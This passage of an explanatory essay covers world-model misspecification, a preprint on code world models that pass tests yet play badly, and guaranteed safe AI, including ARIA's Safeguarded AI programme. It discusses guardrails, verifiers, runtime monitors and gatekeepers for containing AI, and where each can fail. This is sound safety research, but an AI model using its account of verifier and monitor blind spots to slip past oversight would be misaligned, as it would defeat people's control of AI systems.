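An intervention can expose the mistake. Suppose the technician repairs all three faults in 100 machines and tests the lights again. The model predicts that no lights will go on, whichever prior it uses for A, but the loose wires will turn on about five. The chance that none go on is 0.6%. The experiment has to be held out, meaning that nobody used its results to build or adjust the model. A planner also intervenes, so this kind of test is closer to how a planner would use the model than a test on passive records is.

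In some sciences, researchers cannot intervene on the system they study. Cosmologists, for example, have only one observed universe to compare with their simulations. *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* (2025) describes realistic simulators as always misspecified to some degree. Researchers therefore need to find out whether the mismatch affects their conclusions and, if it does, reduce its effect.

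*Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) groups the methods for limiting the damage from misspecification into three families. The first compares simulations with reality through summaries that are less sensitive to the mismatch. The second replaces Bayes' rule with a generalized version that can use a measure of fit more tolerant of mismatch than the likelihood. The third adds an explicit error term for the gap between simulation and reality. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) takes the third approach and assumes that the simulator's parameters keep their physical meaning while something outside the simulator corrupts the data. A loose wire is an example of such corruption, but we could not learn how common it is from the lights alone.

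*Robust Simulation Based Inference* (Tomaselli, Ventura and Wasserman, 2025) presents a test of whether the model fits and confidence sets that remain valid when it does not. These sets are for the parameter value that brings the model closest to the data, which may not be the physically correct value. For the machine with loose wires, the closest prior for A is 0.157, though only 10% of machines have the fault.

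A wrong model can also cause inference errors. A network trained on simulated data has to extrapolate when a real recording is unlike anything the simulator produced. Its answer may be far from what the model implies, and SBC will not show this because it tests the network only on simulated recordings.

### Which answers are cheap to check

Some answers are easy to check against the model even if finding them took a lot of computation. A complete explanation specifies the state of every fault, so anyone can calculate its probability with a few multiplications:

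P(only A, light on) = 0.10 × 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.8 ≈ 0.0745

P(only B, light on) = 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.98 × 0.9 ≈ 0.0397

Given the light, A alone is therefore 1.9 times as probable as B alone, because the probability of the light cancels out of the ratio, as it does in MCMC. For QMR-DT, the same comparison takes at most a few thousand multiplications per positive finding. If a neural network proposes a diagnosis that is more probable under the model than a doctor's, the doctor's computer can confirm this in an instant.

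In complexity theory, a certificate is a short piece of evidence that anyone can check quickly. A better explanation is its own certificate, but a probability such as the 0.592 for fault A generally has none, because it depends on the total probability of all the other explanations. Deciding whether such a probability exceeds a threshold is PP-complete, so if every correct "yes" had a short certificate, PP would lie inside NP, which most theorists consider very unlikely.

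Particular cases can still have certificates. For the lit machine, the three single-fault explanations have a total probability of 0.1296. All combinations of two or more faults have a prior probability of only 0.0078, so they can add at most that much to the total. These two numbers are enough to prove, without examining any combination, that the probability of A lies between 0.54 and 0.60. The proof works because a few explanations account for nearly all the probability, and it would be useless for a patient with dozens of plausible combinations of diseases. This limit matters for Scientist AI because an operator asking how probable harm is wants a marginal probability, and the inference network would usually give one without a certificate.

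### A program that passes its test and still loses

The usual test of a code world model is whether the program reproduces recorded steps. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, a July 2026 preprint by Javier Aguilar Martín, investigates what this test can miss. Its experiments use small games and some hand-built agents, so they show that such misses can occur but not how common they are.

The basic set-up follows Lehrach and colleagues, with a language model from the GPT-5.4 family and about 40 games of random moves. A program passes if it reproduces every step of those games. A tree search then uses the program to play against the same search with the correct rules.

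The test worked on small games with complete rules. Programs that passed it were also right about nearly every position the search visited. For tic-tac-toe, Aguilar Martín checked one program on all 5,478 reachable positions and found no error that could affect the search. A program can pass and still play badly only if it lacks a rule that skilled players often trigger but random players rarely do. Such rules were hard to find. Of six candidates, every one that strongly affected play came up in at least 12% of random games.

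Aguilar Martín therefore built a suitable game by adding a rule to one of the games Lehrach and colleagues invented, a chess-like game on a 5 × 5 board. Games often reach the 100-move limit when the players are skilled but rarely when they move at random. Under the new rule, the player with more material at that limit wins. The rule decided 2.5% of random games and about half of the games between two copies of the tree search, which served as the competent players.

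A version of the game without this rule agreed with the correct one on at least 98% of the positions the search visited. But an agent that used it had a win rate of 0.404, counting draws as half a win, compared with 0.495 when both sides had the correct rules. Each win rate comes from 2,400 games, and their 95% intervals do not overlap. Aguilar Martín wrote the incomplete version by hand so that the missing rule would be the only difference.

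The language model's own programs did worse. When the rulebook left out the new rule, 9 of 20 programs passed the test, all in runs where none of the sampled games had been decided by that rule. Those nine had a win rate of 0.345. With a complete rulebook, all 20 passed and had a win rate of 0.471.

The preprint gives a formula for the expected harm from a rule that the test may miss:

harm = play cost × (1 − rarity)^N

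The play cost is the drop in win rate when the rule is missing, here 0.495 − 0.404 = 0.091. "Rarity" is the probability that a random game triggers the rule, so a rarer rule has a lower value. N is the number of independent random games in the test, and the second factor is the chance that none of them triggers the rule. With a rarity of 0.0253 and 40 games, that chance is 0.36, so the expected harm is about 0.033. A test with 200 games would miss the rule only 0.6% of the time. If the rule were ten times rarer, 200 games would miss it 60% of the time.

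The second factor is exact for independent games, but the play cost has to be measured. Aguilar Martín proves that this cost cannot exceed the probability that the search consults the wrong part of the model at least once in a game.

### More examples did not repair the program

If the rule decides none of the sampled games, no learner can recover it from those games alone, because programs with and without it fit the games equally well. But the language models also failed to learn the rule from games that did show it. In one experiment, they received 200 games at the start and new ones in each round of correction. All 40 programs, 20 from each of two model sizes, still lacked the rule.

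Aguilar Martín then noticed that the error messages had left out the correct values, which made the rule hard to infer. He fixed the messages and repeated the experiment, but all 12 new programs still lacked the rule. Most were otherwise correct. Artificial examples from positions that could not occur in play reduced accuracy, to 0.4% for one program. When the rulebook stated the rule, the model coded it correctly on the first attempt.

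He concludes that the models translated written rules into code and did not infer missing ones. A few runs with Qwen3-Coder-30B and Claude Sonnet gave the same result. He accepts that stronger models might succeed, and none of the models he tested is among the strongest available now. The formula would still apply to any rule that appears in neither the rulebook nor the sample.

### Beacon and the test that catches it

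The same gap can occur in the function that guesses hidden information. Aguilar Martín invented a game called Beacon to show this. Two players each have a hidden type, 0 or 1, and take turns for eight rounds. In each round, only one of two moves is safe for a player's type, and the other loses immediately. Players who survive then guess each other's type, and the player with more correct guesses wins. Anyone who watched can guess easily, because a single safe move reveals the type.

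Skilled players always reach the guessing round, but two random players do so only once in 65,536 games. Aguilar Martín built a model that infers the opponent's type correctly until that round and then reverses it. In 2,000 random test games, all 8,156 of its inferences were correct. It then lost all 1,200 games it played, while two agents with the correct model drew every time.

Testing the game's rules would not have caught the error either, because that never runs the inference function. In another experiment, Aguilar Martín hid the centre square of a tic-tac-toe board from both players and left this out of the rulebook. The language model's program predicted every move's effect correctly, but inferred the possible hidden positions correctly only 18% of the time.

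His remedy is to test on the positions that a planner visits. When he replaced one of the 2,000 random Beacon games with a game played by the search using the correct rules, the test found four errors and rejected the model. The test games should come from a planner that uses a trusted model, because a faulty model could steer the search away from the positions where the model is wrong. They should also be new. If a program was complete before the test began and passes N independent games, with 95% confidence its errors appear in at most about 3/N of games of the kind tested. For 2,000 random games, this limit is 0.15%, but we can infer almost nothing from it about Beacon as skilled players play it. If half of the 2,000 games come from the trusted planner, the limit for that planner's games is about 6/N, or 0.3%.

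Searching Beacon's positions starting with the deepest ones also found the error, after only 17 positions. Beacon suits this search because every unsafe move ends the game, while in most games the number of positions grows exponentially with depth. Both checks also need a correct copy of the game to compare the program with, and nobody has an equivalent for a business or a patient.

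## Guaranteed safe AI: proofs that hold relative to a world model

Bengio and colleagues suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail, which would block another AI system's action if the estimated probability of harm were too high, but that estimate could be too low. Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals that aim for something stronger, a mathematical guarantee that the risk stays below a stated limit. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, build the guarantee from three components:

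- A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier checks the system against the specification, using the world model, and produces a certificate that other people can check.

The AI system can be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier can analyse either the network or its outputs. A valid proof rules out inference errors that would make a dangerous system look safe. The world model itself can still be wrong, which is why Dalrymple and colleagues want people to be able to read it.

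Without a world model, a verifier can only prove facts about inputs and outputs, for example that a robot's motor never exceeds a certain speed. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on what happens next. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the first plan for a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), gives an example of a specification about outcomes:

P(the AI's control harms someone who would have been unharmed if it did nothing) < 0.0001

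To check this, the verifier has to compare what happens if the AI system acts with what happens if it doesn't. If the system already runs a power grid, comparing it with doing nothing means comparing it with a blackout, so a careless controller could meet this specification because most of the people it harmed would have been harmed anyway. Harm is even harder to define for a chatbot that gives advice. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable substitute for harm may stop tracking actual harm once a capable system optimizes against it.

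### From testing to proof

Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned distribution over causal models, which people test by checking whether it gives enough probability to models that scientists wrote |
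| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world |

A weather network such as GraphCast would be at level 1. Dalrymple and colleagues place Bengio's approach at level 2, and programs written by language models between levels 2 and 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them. They expect level 4 to take an immense amount of computation. One system can combine models at different levels, such as a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

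They grade verifiers in the same way, from 0 to 10:

| Level | Verifier | What the user knows when it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing quantitative |
| 1–3 | Tests, from improvised ones to standard sets and random variations | How the system did on those cases |
| 4–5 | Fuzzing, in which a program hunts for inputs that cause failures | Which failures it found |
| 6–7 | Probabilistic inference that would cover every input if it ran forever | An estimate with no limit on its error |
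| 8 | The same, with a formula for how much it has covered so far | How much it has left unchecked |
| 9–10 | A proved upper bound on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read at level 10 | The risk under the world model is no higher than the bound |

They consider levels 8 to 10 necessary for strong guarantees, but their definition of guaranteed safe AI is broader and also includes estimates that converge with more computation. MCMC estimates converge in this way, but MCMC can still miss an important explanation in any practical running time. A system could therefore count as "guaranteed safe" without a reliable limit on its risk today.

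A level 9 proof doesn't need to be short enough for a person to read, because a checking program of a few hundred lines can confirm it. Exact probabilities usually have no short certificate that such a program could check, but loose upper bounds often do.

### An estimate and a bound for one water tank

Suppose the water in a town's tank must stay within 10 cm of a target level, and a neural network adjusts the pump every hour. There are four customers, and each one's demand can move the level by up to 1 cm an hour in either direction. The pump has a 0.001 probability of failing in any hour.

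An engineer could simulate 1,000 days with this model. If the level leaves the safe range on three of them, the estimated risk is 0.3% a day, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.06% to 0.9%. Even if the model's true risk is 0.3% a day, about one in 20 batches of 1,000 days will contain no failures.

A verifier can instead prove an upper bound:

1. It analyses the network and proves that, from any level in the safe range, the pump leaves at most 60% of the deviation from the target.
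2. It adds the worst that the customers can do, which gives 0.6 × 10 + 4 = 10 cm. A level that starts in the safe range is therefore still there an hour later, and the same argument covers every later hour in which the pump works.
3. It treats every pump failure as a disaster. The probability of at least one failure in a day is 1 − 0.999^24, or about 0.024.

The risk is therefore at most 2.4% a day. This bound is eight times the engineer's estimate, because most pump failures do no harm, but it can't be lower than the risk the model implies. Step 2 over-approximates the reachable states, so its range includes every level the tank can reach with a working pump and may include some it can't.

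The bound gets looser as the model grows. With a fifth customer, step 2 gives 11 cm, the argument fails, and the only bound left is 100%. But for the tank to leave the range with a working pump, nearly all five customers would have to push the level the same way for several hours in a row. For n customers, the smallest range r this method can prove satisfies r = 0.6r + n, so r = 2.5n. If each customer independently moves the level up or down by 1 cm with equal probability, and the pump always leaves 60% of the deviation, the standard deviation of the level is only 1.25√n.

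| Customers | Range the method can prove | Standard deviation of the level |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | ±10 cm | 2.5 cm |
| 16 | ±40 cm | 5 cm |
| 100 | ±250 cm | 12.5 cm |

A verifier could get a tighter bound by assuming that the customers act independently. But that assumption is false in a heatwave, when everyone draws water at once, and the loose bound would still hold. Some of the looseness therefore protects against model error.

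Dividing the states into small cells and analysing each one can also tighten a bound, but splitting each of 20 variables into ten parts gives 10^20 cells. Even approximate inference is NP-hard in the worst case, so probably no verifier can compute tight bounds quickly for every model.

### What verifiers have covered so far

Dalrymple and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Radoslav Ivanov and colleagues in which a neural network steered a small autonomous racing car using distance readings from a laser scanner. The researchers wrote a model of the car and its surroundings, trained a dozen networks, and used verification tools to work out where each could take the car. The best tools could handle about 40 laser rays, whereas a typical scan has 1,081. In experiments with a real car, verification was a good guide to safe driving in some settings close to the model, but the real scanner also produced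 faulty readings. The case shows that the method can work on a physical machine, but the machine's surroundings had to be small and well described.

Proofs about ordinary software have reached larger systems, but they take years of work. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for research proposals, verifying the 9,300 lines of code in the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. CompCert, a verified compiler, took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof. The resulting software can be very robust. In HACMS, a programme at the US defence research agency DARPA, vehicles with verified software, including a manned helicopter, withstood intense attacks by professional hackers.

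Language models may reduce the work needed for formal verification. ARIA cites a benchmark of 12,504 specifications on which general-purpose language models wrote programs with valid proofs for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, and 27% of those in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs. A small checker can reject any invalid proof, so nobody has to trust the language model that wrote it. However, these tasks come with a finished specification and require no model of the physical world.

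### Can a model of the world be good enough?

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that strong guarantees about the physical world are out of reach. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the framework's co-authors, replies to him and other critics. It argues that the approach is worth serious investment but does not claim that it will definitely succeed.

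Dickson objects that proofs apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. The reply is that every guarantee is indeed about a model, but an imprecise model can still be correct. For example, a model might limit a temperature to below 50 degrees without specifying its exact value. If the limit is right, a proof can rely on it. The tank model similarly limits its customers' behavior without specifying it exactly.

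This is a good answer to the complaint about imprecision, but it doesn't solve the problem of missing causes. If the tank has a leak that nobody included in the model, the conclusion can be false even though every step of the proof is valid. The reply's second defence is a runtime monitor, which compares observations with the model's predictions and hands control to a cautious backup if they disagree. A monitor could catch a slow leak, but it might react too late if the tank bursts.

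Dickson also thinks a verifier would need detailed and complete data about the starting conditions. The reply says this is true only of deterministic models. The proof for the tank supports this, since it holds for any starting level in the safe range.

He also objects that success with software is little evidence that guarantees will work for physical processes. The guarantee for NASA's Perseverance lander covered its onboard program but not the landing, or even a defective transistor in the computer. The reply argues that a model often needs only the right level of abstraction. Its example is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, which trained in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs and could then beat some human players. The reply acknowledges that nobody had proved a limit on the simulation's error, so the robot is evidence that such models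 can be useful, but not that they can provide guarantees.

Dickson says that advocates promise failure rates of 0%, and that he would find rough estimates much more reasonable. The reply calls this a false choice, because a proof can also establish an upper bound such as 1%, or show that an estimate will converge. It concedes that a converging estimate can miss important possibilities, but says it becomes steadily more trustworthy with more computation. Convergence alone doesn't ensure steady improvement, because an MCMC program can assign more and more probability to a wrong answer before it finds a better one.

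Finally, Dickson expects any guarantees to cover only short periods. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a formula that shows why time matters. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proved specification should hold for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

With hourly steps and an ε of 0.0001, this is 99.8% for a day but only 42% for a year. The value of ε is also a judgment about reality that cannot be proved, although statistical tests can help estimate it for familiar conditions.

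According to the reply, short-term guarantees are useful if the operator renews them. In one design, a powerful controller runs only while the verifier can show that a simpler backup could still return the system to safety, so the verifier needs to check only a few steps ahead. This suits a drone that can land, but it helps little with irreversible actions, such as publishing dangerous information.

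People are probably the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate, and suggest allowing for a set of possible behaviours. This works for water customers because pipes limit how much they can draw. For a chatbot that talks to millions of people, the set of possible reactions might be so large that the verifier could prove almost nothing.

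They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't follow, because such a system might hold its knowledge in a form that people can't read. It would also need to predict the results of only one successful plan, whereas a proof of safety has to cover everything that could go wrong.

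### How ARIA changed its programme

The largest public attempt to build guaranteed safe AI is ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. In the first plan, Dalrymple proposed a "gatekeeper", a workflow in which AI systems would help experts write a readable world model, train a controller and search for a proof that the controller was safe. People would review every change to the model and the specification. He wanted to demonstrate by the end of the programme that such a controller was safer and more effective than existing methods in at least one real domain, such as balancing an electricity grid.

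His larger hope was that competing developers and governments would agree to use superhuman AI only behind gatekeepers. He thought they might do so if gatekeepers could make it safe to use within 15 years and preserve more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI.

ARIA abandoned the machine learning part in 2025, just before it was due to choose a team for £18 million of work. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that new AI models had repeatedly exceeded his expectations, so he expected many of the abilities this team would have developed to appear without ARIA's money. ARIA then cancelled the planned second round of physical applications. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, those projects were meant to demonstrate a safer way of releasing AI than general-purpose chat. They assumed that developers might keep high-risk models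 from the public, which ARIA now considers false.

Nora Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as programme director. In version 2 of *Safeguarded AI*, published in May 2026, she adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme therefore aims to make society more resilient to advanced AI, starting with cybersecurity. The £18 million went into open-source tools that let many AI agents write models, specifications and proofs. These agents would search for certificates that are hard to find but easy to check, like the ±10 cm range for the tank.

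ARIA is now putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, with targets ranging from software for containing AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Its May call for proposals set out eight-week cycles in which a team builds and verifies a component for six weeks, independent attackers try to break it for a week, and the team then chooses its next target. The attackers are needed because a proof can hold even if its specification is incomplete or the model omits a real method of attack. ARIA also funds theoretical work on world models. Its *Safeguarded AI* project list has 22 theory teams, including one led by Fernando Rosas, lead author on the paper *AI in a vat*.

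ARIA says it made the change because of faster AI progress and worse political prospects. It does not report a failed attempt to verify a power grid controller, so the change is weak evidence that the method cannot work there. But the new focus avoids much of Dickson's criticism. ARIA limits its claims to "pure cyber" attacks, which send data to a computer and exploit how its code behaves, because the possible behaviour of code is bounded and people can in principle describe all of it. It excludes deception of staff, misconfigured systems and physical side channels, and cites estimates that pure cyber attacks account for 30–40% of the total cost of cyberattacks. Success would show that AI can greatly reduce the work of producing software proofs, which any version of guaranteed safe AI needs, but it would reveal little about whether people can model a grid or a hospital well enough.

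Ammann still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later targets, and the first round of physical applications will continue until it is complete. One team in that round interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of how it works. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and its second plan leaves open whether AI models will remain steerable enough through 2030 to help with this work. A proof checker can catch an agent's invalid proof, but people still have to notice if the agent has written the wrong world model.
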